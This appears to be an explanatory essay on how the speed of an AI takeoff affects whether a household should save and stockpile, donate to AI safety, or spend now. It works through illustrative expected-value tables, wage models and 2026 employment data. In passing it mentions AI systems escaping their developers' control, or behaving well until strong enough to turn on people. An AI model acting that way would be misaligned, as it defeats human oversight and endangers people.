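# How the speed of AI takeoff changes the value of preparing for oneself, helping others, or spending now

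## What takeoff speed means and what one person can do

An AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. The usual starting point is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. Writers often call the end point superintelligence. Economists who study the same change tend to speak of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Some people who expect a takeoff think it will last weeks, and others think it will last a decade or more. Its length affects whether someone with a little spare money or time should use it to protect their own household, help the change go well for everybody, or enjoy life now.

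The main reason to expect a takeoff is a feedback loop in which each generation of AI shortens the wait for the next. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *Davidson on takeoff speeds* gives the example of a coding assistant that does 1 percent of the work of building the next AI system. A better assistant might do 5 percent, and a later one 50 percent. An AGI could by definition do all of it, and could work faster than people and in millions of copies.

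Takeoff speed is the length of the period that follows. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, which is too short for most people and institutions to respond. Older texts call it "FOOM". A gradual takeoff lasts years, and AI transforms the economy before it becomes far more capable than people. Many writers call this a slow or continuous takeoff, but "continuous" can mislead, because a change can happen without a sudden jump and still be over in a few months.

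The labels have also shifted over time. According to the research group AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* defined a fast takeoff as lasting minutes to days, a moderate one as months or years, and a slow one as decades or centuries. Much of what people now call slow would have been moderate by Bostrom's definitions. Tom Davidson, in a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, starts from an earlier point and measures the time from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. People who expect the same events can therefore disagree about whether to call the takeoff fast.

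### Speed and timelines

Timelines are how long it will be until AGI arrives, which is separate from takeoff speed. Either short or long timelines can go with either a fast or a slow takeoff, which gives four combinations.

*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by the AI Futures Project, describes a takeoff that is both soon and fast. A superhuman coder, a superhuman AI researcher and then superintelligence arrive within months of one another in 2027. The project considers these dates highly uncertain.

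OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, hoped that AGI would come soon and that takeoff would be gradual. In *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023), he wrote that many at the company thought short timelines with a slow takeoff the safest of the four combinations of timeline and speed. He reasoned that developers could coordinate more easily if AGI came early, and that there would be less of a "compute overhang", a stock of computing power that a new AI method could suddenly put to use. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts away from sudden AGI breakthrough theory*, the company later stopped expecting one dramatic breakthrough and came to describe AGI as a process of steady improvements.

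*Late and fast.* In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, expects that today's language models will never reach superintelligence. He thinks a different kind of AI, one that works more like the human brain, will reach it in "probably 5 to 25 years". Once that kind of AI looks relevant, superintelligence would follow in zero to two years. At the short end, a single training run might get there in a week. In *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* (February 2026), he accepted that coding agents had become impressive, but he still expected the new kind of AI and still held that language models have shortcomings that will not go away.

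In a late and gradual takeoff, for example, AI might match people around 2055 and then take another twenty or thirty years to pull far ahead. A child born now could spend a whole career working during the takeoff.

Timelines determine how long a household has to prepare, and takeoff speed determines how much it can still do once the change is plainly under way. In the scenario Byrnes describes, a person might have two decades to save but almost no chance to react. In Altman's preferred quadrant, a person would have less time to prepare but years to retrain, move house or change their mind. OpenAI argued for a gradual transition partly because it would give people and institutions time to understand what was happening and adapt.

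A takeoff may also change speed. Altman wrote that OpenAI expected the final stages of the transition to happen pretty quickly, even if it started slowly. Someone who finds the pace manageable in the early years can't safely assume it will stay that way.

### A test for gradual takeoff

In 2018 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the work of making AI systems pursue what people want them to), proposed using world economic output to tell a slow takeoff from a fast one. Under his test, which AI Impacts reproduces, a takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. Christiano also included an eight-year doubling before a two-year one.

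Both rates would be far above today's growth rate. At about 3 percent growth a year, roughly the recent pace, world output takes some 23 years to double. Doubling in eight years needs about 9 percent a year, in four years about 19 percent, and in one year 100 percent. So even in Christiano's "slow" takeoff, the world would for a time grow faster than almost any country ever has. He calls it slow because very powerful AI would reshape the economy for years before overwhelmingly powerful AI appears.

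Two invented paths show how the test sorts them. Each begins with world output at 100.

| Year | Gradual: growth in the year | Gradual: output | Fast: growth in the year | Fast: output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 110 | 3% | 103 |
| 2 | 15% | 127 | 3% | 106 |
| 3 | 20% | 152 | 3% | 109 |
| 4 | 25% | 190 | 4% | 114 |
| 5 | 30% | 247 | 4% | 118 |
| 6 | 50% | 370 | 5% | 124 |
| 7 | 100% | 740 | 100% | 248 |

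On the gradual path, output more than doubles over years 2 to 5, well before it doubles in a single year in year 7. On the fast path, output grows by at most about 17 percent over any four years before year 7, so it fails the test of doubling over four years before doubling in one.

In a gradual takeoff, a family would notice the changes early. Some jobs would vanish and others would pay unusually well. Prices and rents would change in ways their parents never saw, and governments would be arguing over taxes and benefits. The family's income might not rise along with output, since the gains could go mostly to other people. But the family would have several years to respond to these changes, good or bad.

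On the fast path the same family has six fairly normal years. Wages, mortgage rates and grocery bills give it almost no reason to change its plans, and the official figures for year 7 come out only after the year is over. Byrnes expects something close to this and contrasts his view with Christiano's. He expects superintelligence to arrive without prior economic upheaval, in a world with better chips and cheaper chatbots, which people take for granted as they do mobile phones.

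The test tracks economic output, which makes it a weak alarm for dangers that may be more urgent to a household. An AI-assisted cyberattack, an engineered disease, or an AI system that escapes its developers' control could do its damage before growth picks up at all. A takeoff that is gradual by Christiano's definition can still leave little warning of a particular disaster.

### Three uses for a spare dollar or hour

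Suppose someone has paid the bills and has something left over. There are three broad things to do with it.

Private preparation means building up money, goods, skills, health or legal status to protect one's own household during the transition. The forum post *On prepping personal households for AI doom scenarios* separates measures that suit one disaster from measures that suit nearly all of them. A tornado shelter in the cellar, for example, is no use in a flood. Specific measures are hard to choose because nobody can say how a FOOM would affect a household. Stored water, food, blankets and torches are cheap and might help whatever happens.

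Altruistic action means work or donations intended to make the transition go better for everyone, such as doing or funding alignment research, or working on AI policy. Present consumption means spending money or time on things enjoyed now, such as a long trip, fewer working hours, or more evenings with one's children.

Preparing for oneself, helping others and spending now can overlap. Exercise is preparation for people who dislike it and consumption for people who don't. A well-paid job in AI safety can serve all three purposes at once, and savings can be donated later. Money can be kept for next year, but time can't, except by using it to build skills or improve health. Advice that makes sense for a person's savings may therefore be wrong for their free time.

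The three options should be compared by their marginal value, which is the benefit of one more dollar or hour given what one has already spent. The first week's supply of drinking water could be worth a great deal in an emergency, and the tenth week's much less. So the first few hundred dollars of preparation can be worthwhile even if the next few thousand are not. Ben Norman (2026) reasons this way in *When Is It Worth Personally Preparing for AI Disasters?*, recommending cheap, broadly useful steps and then advising readers to turn to other things, such as preventing bad outcomes. Norman puts the sensible limit at perhaps a week of effort and a few hundred pounds.

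Marginal value also depends on which future turns out to be the real one, and nobody knows that in advance. The standard way to handle this is expected value. List the possible scenarios, estimate how likely each is, estimate what the next dollar would be worth in each, multiply, and add up:

expected value of an option = sum over scenarios of (probability of the scenario × marginal value of the option in that scenario)

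For example, suppose a couple has $100 to spend on either a backup battery or a good dinner. The battery is worth 1,000 units of benefit if there is a long power cut in the coming year and 10 if there isn't, while the dinner is worth 80 either way. If the chance of a power cut is 5 percent, the battery's expected value is 0.05 × 1,000 + 0.95 × 10 = 59.5, so they should buy the dinner. At 10 percent, it is 0.10 × 1,000 + 0.90 × 10 = 109, so they should buy the battery. A second battery might be worth only 200 in a power cut and nothing otherwise. At the same 10 percent chance, its expected value is 20, so they should spend the next $100 on dinner.

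Like the power cut, takeoff speed matters to the decision only if it changes what the next dollar or hour achieves. If an option would achieve nothing in a fast takeoff, the case for it has to rest on the other scenarios, however likely a fast takeoff is. Leverage is how much good a given amount of money or work does if a particular scenario is the real one. An unlikely scenario can still decide the matter if leverage in it is high.

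*How much money should we be saving for retirement?*, a rough draft on the Effective Altruism Forum (a site for people who try to do the most good with their money and careers), gives a simple example of the method. It proposes estimating the chance that transformative AI will not have arrived by the time one retires, and scaling one's retirement saving by that chance. This expected-value calculation treats savings as worthless if the AI does arrive, so anyone who thinks savings would still buy something should give them a value above zero in that case.

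The hardest part of comparing preparation, consumption and altruistic action is deciding how much strangers' welfare counts. Preparation and consumption benefit the person who pays for them, while altruistic action mostly benefits strangers. Two people who agree on every probability can still choose differently because they weigh strangers' welfare differently.

### The claim about speed

*Importance of knowing about AI takeoff*, an entry on Issa Rice's Issawiki, says that in a FOOM it is "unlikely that there are any selfish actions that benefit individuals". It says a person should therefore shift resources from such actions to altruistic ones, such as helping with alignment, or to short-term consumption. With a more continuous takeoff, "AI prepping becomes relatively more important".

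The claim leaves open how to divide the freed resources between helping others and enjoying the present. Preparation also becomes only "relatively" more important in a gradual takeoff, so it could still come second to other uses. The advice to help others assumes that help still achieves something in a fast takeoff, but a takeoff too fast for a stockpile to be useful might also be too fast for a donation to be. Each half of the claim assumes a particular speed, but a real person has only probabilities for different speeds, so the claim needs testing with numbers.

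The entry contains only three bullet points and a note to add more from Christiano's 2018 essay. The other two bullets are about threats worth thinking about early, such as AI-powered propaganda, and whether small failures will give warning or AI will behave well until it is strong enough to turn on people. The arguments for and against the claim are elsewhere, in forum posts, economics papers and essays.

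Five other views relevant to the same choice differ over what savings will be worth after the transition, what one person's help achieves, and how much warning there will be.

- A personal safety margin pays off when change is gradual, since there is time to use it, and Norman sees most use for preparation in what he calls "messy middle" scenarios, where things go badly wrong but a prepared household still does better than an unprepared one.
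- People should build up capital before their labour loses its value; *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* gives the example of $1,000 that grows to $1,000,000 by 2040, when there may be far better things to buy, while doubting whether capital will keep any worth at all.
- People should spend more now, because a future of great abundance or of catastrophe would make much of their saving pointless.
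- Helping others comes first, and Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds a reason to start early: some problems will arrive before there is any trustworthy superintelligence to solve them, and some remedies, such as agreements to share power, are feasible only beforehand.
- A person who can't tell which speed is coming should look for one plan that does tolerably well at all of them.

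## The view that a fast takeoff makes private preparation useless

Savings and stockpiles help only people who survive the transition and still need them. They won't help if everyone dies, and nobody will need them if AI brings plenty to all. If life goes on much as before, a household that prepared has spent time and money on a disaster that didn't happen. Preparation helps only in a disaster that the household survives. People who expect a fast takeoff think such a disaster is unlikely, so they would rather give the money away or enjoy it now.

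Ben Norman reasons in much this way in *When is it worth personally preparing for AI disasters?*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in July 2026. Norman thinks AI could upend the world within two to four years. He argues that even the best bunker won't help if misaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with people's) kills everyone, and that preparing has little point if things carry on as normal. That leaves disasters that most people survive, such as a pandemic far worse than COVID-19, cyberattacks on infrastructure, a rogue AI that people eventually contain, large riots, or a conflict between states.

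For these Norman suggests a respirator, better cybersecurity, and food, water and medicine for a week or two. People with enough space and money might store supplies for a month or two, though Norman finds the benefit of the extra weeks less clear. All of this should fit within Norman's limit of about a week of time and a few hundred pounds. Norman sees serious "prepping" as more of an aesthetic than a calculated choice.

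Norman sorts futures by how bad they are and does not consider takeoff speed. Applying the argument to takeoff speed requires showing that savings are worthless in both the best and worst futures, and that a fast takeoff makes those futures more likely.

### Are savings worthless at the extremes?

Private preparation is useless if everyone dies. *You can't really bet on doom* explains why financial preparation fails too. Someone who bets on a market collapse will probably lose money for years while waiting for it. If civilisation then collapses, the winnings will be in a currency that buys nothing, and the people who owe them may be impossible to find.

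A weaker argument is that AI and robots will produce so much that everyone can have whatever they want, with or without savings. Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, is its best-known advocate. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk says saving for retirement is irrelevant*, reports his advice not to worry about putting money away for retirement in 10 or 20 years, because "it won't matter". But abundant production doesn't guarantee everyone a share. Gulf News' *Elon Musk's bold AI prediction* raises the questions of who will own the machines and how people will divide up energy and land. Musk has proposed that governments pay citizens directly, but nobody has settled how to fund the payments.

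AI would also have to create extreme abundance before savings stopped mattering. In *AI may be useful, but you still need to save for retirement*, a Straits Times columnist who is optimistic about AI considers a future in which it speeds up innovation itself and cures cancer. People would then live longer and have more years of retirement to pay for. They would still want human carers, whose wages would probably rise. The columnist thinks saving is unnecessary only if AI kills everyone. That is persuasive for a world in which AI makes people a good deal richer, but not for the one Musk has in mind, where care is nearly free as well. A fast takeoff that went well could produce something like that.

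If nothing much changes, special preparation for AI like a cellar full of tinned food will have been mostly a waste, but ordinary saving like a pension will not. A commenter under *No one in my org puts money in their pension* says of American retirement accounts that people will want money when they retire if the future turns out to be a vague continuation of the present.

### How speed narrows the band

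A survivable AI disaster requires AI that is strong enough to do great damage but too weak, or too well controlled, to kill everyone or take permanent control. The period when AI is at that stage may last years in a gradual takeoff but only weeks in a fast one, which leaves less time for such a disaster.

Suppose the chance of a serious but survivable disaster is 10 percent for each year the world spends at that stage. Over eight years, the chance of at least one is about 57 percent. Over two months, it is under 2 percent. A fast takeoff would pack more change into each month, so the monthly risk would probably be higher. But even if it were ten times higher, the chance over two months would be about 17 percent. The 10 percent figure is invented, but the comparison would hold for many others.

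A fast takeoff also leaves people little time to use their preparations. Six months of living expenses help someone who needs that long to find another job, but they do little for someone who loses a job in March if by May either nobody needs a job or nobody is alive. Retraining and moving to another country take longer than those two months.

In a fast takeoff, governments and companies are also less likely to correct a bad start. In a slow transition, people can notice a problem, argue about it and try a remedy. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that very rapid change would by default leave no time for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Without correction, a transition that starts badly is more likely to end very badly, so the partial failures that a household could prepare for become less likely.

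A commenter on the LessWrong forum post *Is it time to talk about AI doomsday prepping yet?* goes further, arguing that AI scenarios "mostly separate into worlds where everyone lives and worlds where everyone dies". The commenter describes the near misses as strange or oppressive societies in which a bunker would be no use.

Other commenters there disagree. One expects that an AI trying to get rid of people would choose a quick method that used few resources, and that such a method might miss small groups living far from cities without modern technology. Another thinks survivors are much more likely if the disaster is an accident caused by narrow AI, meaning a system built for one kind of task, because it wouldn't try to kill whoever was left. The first objection may be right, but it gives little support to private preparation as most people would practise it. Surviving that way would mean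 living in a forest hut with stone tools, and a few thousand dollars of extra savings wouldn't bring anyone much closer to that. The second objection matters more, since a respirator or a month's food could help after such an accident.

A commenter under *Preparing for the apocalypse might help prevent it* makes a broader argument, which implies that preparing today is pointless at any takeoff speed. If AI develops relatively slowly and ends in a collapse that people survive, the commenter expects there will be plenty of time to prepare later. The commenter also sees no significant probability of a collapse that comes with little warning but that preparing now would still help with. This argument seems too strong to me only because some preparations become impossible once everybody wants them.

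Norman warns that respirators could sell out quickly in a severe pandemic, and nobody can save ten years' income in the year they lose their job.

### An illustrative calculation

All the figures below are invented to illustrate the effect of speed. The calculation compares the value of a dollar set aside with that of a dollar spent today, which counts as 1 whatever happens later.

If nothing changes, the saved dollar is also worth 1. In a gradual disruption it is worth 3, because it might pay the rent after a lost job. After a fast takeoff that goes well it is worth 0.1, because nearly everything is cheap. After a fast catastrophe it is worth 0.

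Maria mostly expects gradual disruption, and Joe mostly expects a fast takeoff. Each works out the expected value of the saved dollar.

| Scenario | Value of a saved dollar | Maria's probability | Maria's result | Joe's probability | Joe's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 1 | 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Gradual disruption | 3 | 0.6 | 1.80 | 0.1 | 0.30 |
| Fast, good outcome | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.035 |
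| Fast, catastrophe | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.35 | 0 |
| Total | | 1 | 2.01 | 1 | 0.535 |

For Maria, a saved dollar is worth about twice as much as a spent one, so she should prepare. For Joe, a saved dollar is worth only about 0.54 times as much as a spent one, so he should spend it or give it away. They agree about what money would do in each scenario and disagree only about how likely each scenario is.

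Nobody knows the right probabilities. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collects estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. At the extremes, the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99.99 percent, and the AI researcher Yann LeCun considers a catastrophe much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, says 10 to 20 percent and adds that anyone giving such a number is "just making a wild guess". In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), the economists Growiec and Prettner also say there is high uncertainty about the probabilities of the scenarios, which range from extinction to a world without scarcity.

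Someone can be quite unsure about takeoff speed and still get a clear answer on whether to save or spend, unless their estimate is close to the threshold where the answer changes. If the chance that nothing changes stays at 20 percent and the chance of a fast takeoff is split evenly between good and bad outcomes, saving beats spending whenever the chance of gradual disruption is above about 26 percent. That threshold rises to about 39 percent if a saved dollar is worth 2 in a disruption instead of 3.

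By the same method, Norman's small budget makes sense even for Joe, who gives gradual disruption a 10 percent chance. For him, something useful only in a disruption is worth buying only if its value in one would be more than ten times its price. A £30 respirator could easily be worth that much if it kept someone out of hospital during a pandemic, but a thirtieth week of tinned food could not.

The calculation leaves out what savings do for a person today. According to Mint's *If AI could end humanity, why save for retirement?*, Business Insider asked six AI safety experts how they manage their own money. Zvi Mowshowitz, who founded the policy nonprofit Balsa Research, puts the chance of an AI-driven catastrophe or extinction in his lifetime at roughly 70 percent. He still plans for retirement, partly for his family's peace of mind. With Joe's probabilities, saving would make sense only if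 peace of mind were worth at least about 0.47 for each dollar saved.

The experts' decisions about saving don't closely follow their estimates of catastrophe. Yampolskiy, who gave Business Insider a figure of 99.9 percent over the next century, saves because he might survive. His estimate covers a hundred years, and a person could retire and spend the money long before then. If a saved dollar had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of being useful, it would have to be worth a thousand times as much as a dollar today to justify saving it. Adam Gleave, who runs the research nonprofit FAR.AI, gives a 15 percent chance of catastrophe over several decades. He is saving more than before because he thinks AI could eliminate jobs, which is close to Maria's reasoning.

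### Where the calculation can fail

The value of 0.1 after a good fast takeoff depends on everyone getting plenty, however much they owned before. Suppose instead that people's wealth at the time determines their share of the gains, and a saved dollar is worth 5. Joe's total then rises from about 0.54 to 2.25, so he should save, even though his beliefs about takeoff speed haven't changed.

Even a modest chance that prior wealth will decide people's shares could change Joe's mind. Saving breaks even for him if a dollar is worth about 1.43 after a good fast takeoff. If he thinks it will be worth 5 if prior wealth decides the shares and 0.1 if it doesn't, he needs only about a 27 percent chance of the first outcome to break even. One commenter under *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* finds it possible that money invested when growth accelerates will fix people's shares for millions of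 years, while John-Clark Levin, who wrote the post, thinks an ordinary saver's extra few thousand dollars is very unlikely to matter. This is the weakest point in the case against saving, because the role of prior wealth depends on law and politics after the takeoff, not only on the takeoff's speed.

The reversal applies only to things that could count as wealth. Company shares might entitle Joe to part of the gains, but his respirator and tinned food won't. So a fast takeoff can make stockpiling pointless and investing worthwhile for the same person.

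The table also treats gradual disruption and fast takeoff as alternatives, but the second may follow the first. AI might replace workers for several years and then improve enormously in a few months. A household would need its savings during those years, and would get their full benefit whatever happened next. Suppose half of Joe's 70 percent chance of a fast takeoff comes after a disruption of this kind, and he spends the saved dollar during it at a value of 3. His total becomes about 1.57, and saving is again the better choice. This holds only if he spends the money in time, so savings locked away until he is 67 would not help him.

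A gradual takeoff can end in catastrophe too. *Nice-ish, smooth takeoff probably kills us in a few decades* describes a smooth transition to superintelligence that may be somewhat nice, though nobody has fully solved the alignment problem. The post guesses that most biological humans would die, or die out, 10 to 80 years later. This is one person's guess, but it shows that a slow start doesn't guarantee that savings will be useful.

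If a third of Maria's gradual scenarios end before she can use the money, the average value in that row falls from 3 to 2 and her total falls from 2.01 to 1.41, which makes saving less valuable but doesn't change her decision. Timing matters more than the total shows. If the end comes after ten years, a thirty-year-old never draws a pension, but money that covered expenses after a job loss in the third year has fully served its purpose.

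### Giving or spending

If saving is a bad use of Joe's next dollar, he still has to choose between giving it away and spending it. The calculation counts only benefits to Joe, so it can't be used to compare the two. Commenters on *How much money should we be saving for retirement?* mention spending on a bucket list, in case there is no later opportunity, and donating to reduce the risk of catastrophe. One adds that even a committed donor might want to keep some money in case it still matters in the future.

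To compare a gift with a dinner, Joe needs to know what the gift achieves and how much he cares about the people it helps. Suppose a dollar spent on himself brings 1 unit of benefit, and a dollar given to AI safety brings strangers 50. If he counts a stranger's benefit at a hundredth of his own, the gift is worth 0.5 to him and he should have the dinner. If he counts it at a twentieth, the gift is worth 2.5, more than anything else on his list. A fast takeoff could make the 50 much smaller by leaving too little time for the gift to have any effect.

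Joe's savings don't affect whether a catastrophe happens, so he can ignore the catastrophe row of the table when he decides whether to save. A gift might make a catastrophe slightly less likely, which the table doesn't show. If a gift does help, preventing the catastrophe could be the main reason to give, even though savings would be worth nothing in that case.

Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, puts little value on saving for retirement but a high value on preventing extinction from AI. Mint's *Why AI safety expert Nate Soares stopped saving for retirement* reports that he puts the chance of human extinction from AI within ten years above 50 percent and hasn't paid into his retirement account for a decade. He has worked on AI alignment for more than twelve years, and he says extinction isn't inevitable. Someone who shared his estimate but cared less about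 strangers, or doubted that their own work would make a difference, could stop saving for the same reason and spend the money on a long holiday.

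## The view that a gradual takeoff rewards a personal safety margin

Maria valued a saved dollar at 3 in a gradual disruption because it might pay the rent after a lost job. That is plausible if AI takes over work piece by piece over years, since many people could lose their income long before governments agree on how to support them. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 415* describes such hardship as temporary, but argues that savings are worth having because workers in the first industries AI affects might suffer for longer than their money lasts.

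Suppose Ana, a translator, loses her job and needs 14 months to retrain and find another. She spends $3,000 a month, and unemployment benefit pays half of that for the first six months. She needs $9,000 of her own for those six months and $24,000 for the other eight, or $33,000 in all. If the government extended the benefit to the full 14 months, she would need only $21,000. If she saves only $21,000 and the government doesn't extend the benefit, her money runs out four months before she starts her new job.

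Stored supplies would also help in the survivable disasters that could happen during a gradual takeoff, such as a medicine shortage or a cyberattack that stops card payments. Engineers, lorry drivers and health officials would probably still be there to restore services before the supplies ran out, and the household could restock before the next emergency.

### How automation could raise wages and then cut them

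Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, expects average wages to rise before they fall. In *The skills AI will make more valuable (and how to learn them)* (2025), he explains that automation makes some tasks cheap, so output comes to depend on the remaining tasks, and an hour spent on those becomes more valuable. Employers may want more people in a partly automated job, because each gets more done. These effects end when machines can do the remaining tasks too.

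His example is the bank teller. Cash machines cut the number of tellers per branch from 21 to 13, but they made branches so much cheaper to run that banks opened far more of them. Total teller employment rose for two decades, and tellers spent their time talking to customers instead of counting money. Employment peaked in 2008 and has since fallen, probably because of online banking.

GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, extends this reasoning to the whole economy. Todd reports that under its default assumptions, wages rise about tenfold and then crash in the late 2030s, when AI takes over the last tasks that needed people. If people stay necessary for just 1 percent of tasks, wages in the model keep rising indefinitely, with everybody working on that 1 percent.

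These are averages, so they don't help Ana if AI can do all of her job. She gains from the boom only if she can move to work that is still scarce, and she needs money to live on while she does.

Matthew Barnett set out the case for an eventual crash in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, which Epoch AI published in January 2025. He starts from a standard formula for an economy's output:

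Y = A × L^a × K^b × W^c

Y is output, A is the level of technology, L is labour, K is physical capital such as machines and buildings, and W is land. The exponents are positive and add up to 1. In a competitive market, the wage equals the extra output from one more unit of labour:

wage = a × A × L^(a−1) × K^b × W^c

Because a is less than 1, the exponent on L is negative, so adding labour lowers the wage if nothing else changes. Barnett argues that an AI able to do any job counts as extra labour, and that companies could multiply it much faster than they can build railways. The table uses invented exponents (0.6 for labour, 0.3 for capital and 0.1 for land), keeps land fixed, and sets today's wage at 100.

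| Change from today | Labour, including AI | Capital | Technology | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | ×1 | ×1 | ×1 | 100 |
| Only AI labour grows | ×10 | ×1 | ×1 | 40 |
| Capital keeps pace | ×10 | ×10 | ×1 | 79 |
| Technology doubles as well | ×10 | ×10 | ×2 | 159 |
| Labour and capital keep growing, technology stops | ×1,000 | ×1,000 | ×2 | 100 |
| The same, further on | ×100,000 | ×100,000 | ×2 | 63 |

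Barnett finds it plausible that faster invention will keep wages rising for many years, even after AGI is in wide use. He expects them to fall in the long run, because invention will run into physical limits while land and energy stay scarce. Wages could then drop below the cost of a person's food, since an AI worker needs only energy. He puts the chance of this at roughly 1 in 3 within 20 years and 2 in 3 within 100.

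One reply is that AI should count as capital, because it is a tool that people use. In the same formula, multiplying capital by ten without adding labour doubles the wage to about 200. Power looms and trains replaced workers, yet wages rose through the industrial age because the machines needed operators, cheaper goods sold in greater quantities, and new industries appeared. Licensing rules and customers' preference for dealing with a person could also keep people in many jobs for a long time.

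This reply is strong as long as AI needs people to direct it or finish the work. It fails if AI can do every task, including new ones, because a machine that needs no operator adds to labour in the formula. Another reply, that people can always trade on what they are relatively best at, doesn't show that wages will hold up either. As Barnett points out, comparative advantage guarantees that trade benefits both sides, but not that anyone can live on what they earn from it.

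Barnett and his critics can both accept that for some years there will be well-paid work for people who can reach it. A safety margin is useful throughout that period. If wages then crashed for good, an emergency fund would only delay the problem, and people would have to live on benefits, charity or investments.

### Which preparations work at which speed

Todd gives broader advice in *How can an ordinary person prepare for AGI?* (2024), much of it about acting before an intelligence explosion, while a career or a move abroad is still possible. John-Clark Levin wrote *Eleven practical ways to prepare for AGI* for people who, like him, think AGI is likely within a decade. Neither author sorts the advice by takeoff speed. The last column below is an inference from their reasons and from how long each measure takes to bring benefits.

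| Measure | Reason | Speed at which it still works |
|---|---|---|
| Savings for living costs (Todd) | They replace wages if pay collapses | Gradual, with time to spend them |
| Skills AI lacks (Todd) | Scarce human work pays more | Gradual, if training ends before AI catches up |
| Informed contacts (Todd) | They help with decisions when the stakes are high and the facts unclear | Mostly gradual |
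| Citizenship of the US or a close ally (Todd) | Countries that control AI wealth may share it with their citizens | Either, if obtained beforehand |
| A safe home outside the city, community and mental resilience (Todd) | They help in a period of disorder | Either, if the disorder is survivable |
| Food, water and medicine for a week or two | They cover a break in supplies | Either, if the break is short |
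| Offline copies of precious files (Levin) | A cyberattack could destroy online ones | Either |
| Fewer deadly risks, such as motorcycles and drunk driving (Levin) | Medicine may lengthen lives, so an early death would cost more years | Either, if the outcome is good |
| Strong relationships (Levin) | Jobs that depend on trust may resist automation longest | Gradual for the job, either for the friendship |
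| Slow pleasures and good character (Levin) | Quick digital rewards could spoil a good future, and virtue will set people apart when intelligence is cheap | Either |
| The family trip now, and time with elderly relatives (Levin) | Money may add less to life later, and the oldest may die before medicine can help them | Either |
| Care about what one does in public (Levin) | Future AI may identify people in old footage | Either |
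| No rush to have children, hope of later cures, and less worry over small environmental costs (Levin) | Medicine and technology may improve greatly in the 2030s | Either, but only if the advances come soon |

Savings and skills are the preparations that depend most on a gradual takeoff, and they also take the most time and money to acquire. The value of easier preparations, such as spending an afternoon copying photographs to a drive, hardly depends on takeoff speed.

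Levin's advice on children needs more caution than the rest. He expects childbearing in one's forties to become roughly as routine in the 2030s as it is for women in their thirties now, and he doesn't want people to settle for the wrong partner. But the treatments this depends on could arrive late, and a woman who waited for them would have lost fertile years. A gradual takeoff makes such a delay more likely.

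Todd looks for work that is hard for AI, needed to put AI to use, in demand as it gets cheaper, and hard for other people to learn. His examples include using AI to solve real problems, managing people, building an audience's trust, getting things done in government, and skilled physical work in unpredictable places. He is much less sure about coding, routine office work, illustration and driving. He also warned that AI might soon overtake most people at long, messy projects, because it was already improving at them.

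By July 2026, Todd was advising people to keep moving to whatever bottleneck AI can't yet clear, according to SuperDataScience's *How to Find Solid Career Ground in the AI Era* (2026). That works only if people can retrain faster than the bottlenecks disappear. Suppose a two-year course costs Ana $40,000 in fees and lost pay, then raises her earnings by $20,000 a year. She breaks even four years after starting. If the skill stays scarce for six years from the start of the course, she gains $40,000, but if AI catches up after three, she loses $20,000. Todd recommends avoiding long training periods, and a three-month course would be much less risky at almost any takeoff speed.

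Citizenship, by contrast, can take years to obtain but is useful immediately afterwards, so a person who already has it keeps its benefits even if the takeoff lasts a month. Its value depends on whether the state survives and chooses to share.

### Evidence from the labour market in 2026

Todd guessed in 2025 that entry-level office jobs would struggle while companies took on more managers to oversee AI. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) found a pattern that partly fits his guess. They used payroll records for 3.5 to 5 million American workers a month at the same set of firms from January 2021 to June 2026, and ranked occupations by how many of their tasks AI could help with or do.

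Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three fifths. Employment in the exposed group is 19 percent lower than if it had kept pace with the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). The gap was 15 percent in data up to July 2025. Experienced workers have no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent.

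The gap opened because firms hired fewer young people. Young workers in exposed occupations were no more likely than before to leave or lose their jobs, and base pay hardly changed. Employment fell mainly where people use AI to do a task for them, and held steady or rose where they use it as a helper, a pattern Todd's account predicts.

French data look similar. Alliancy's *Les recrutements des jeunes décrochent dans les métiers exposés* (2026) describes a Banque de France study that combined official hiring records with a survey of about 6,000 firms. Permanent hires of people aged 21 to 29 fell by 28 percent in the most exposed occupations between November 2022 and March 2026, compared with 8 percent in the least exposed. The gap almost disappears after age 50. Permanent contracts also ended less often, and the roughly 600 firms that used AI heavily had no significant fall in total jobs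 compared with the rest.

Experience may protect people who already have a job better than people who need a new one. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports that the credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory compared vacancies across occupations within the same sector. Since ChatGPT's launch, vacancies had grown 12.4 percent less for every extra 10 percentage points of exposure to AI. The shortfall was about as large for jobs requiring more than four years' experience as for beginners' jobs. Germany and Sweden had similar shortfalls.

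A safety margin may need to cover a longer job search even when layoffs have become less likely. Suppose an accountant's chance of losing her job has fallen by 10 percent, but finding another would now take 50 percent longer. Her expected time without pay has risen by 35 percent (0.9 × 1.5 = 1.35), even though her own workplace seems calm. New entrants to the job market have been worst affected so far, and they have had the least time to save, so they may have to rely on their parents' savings.

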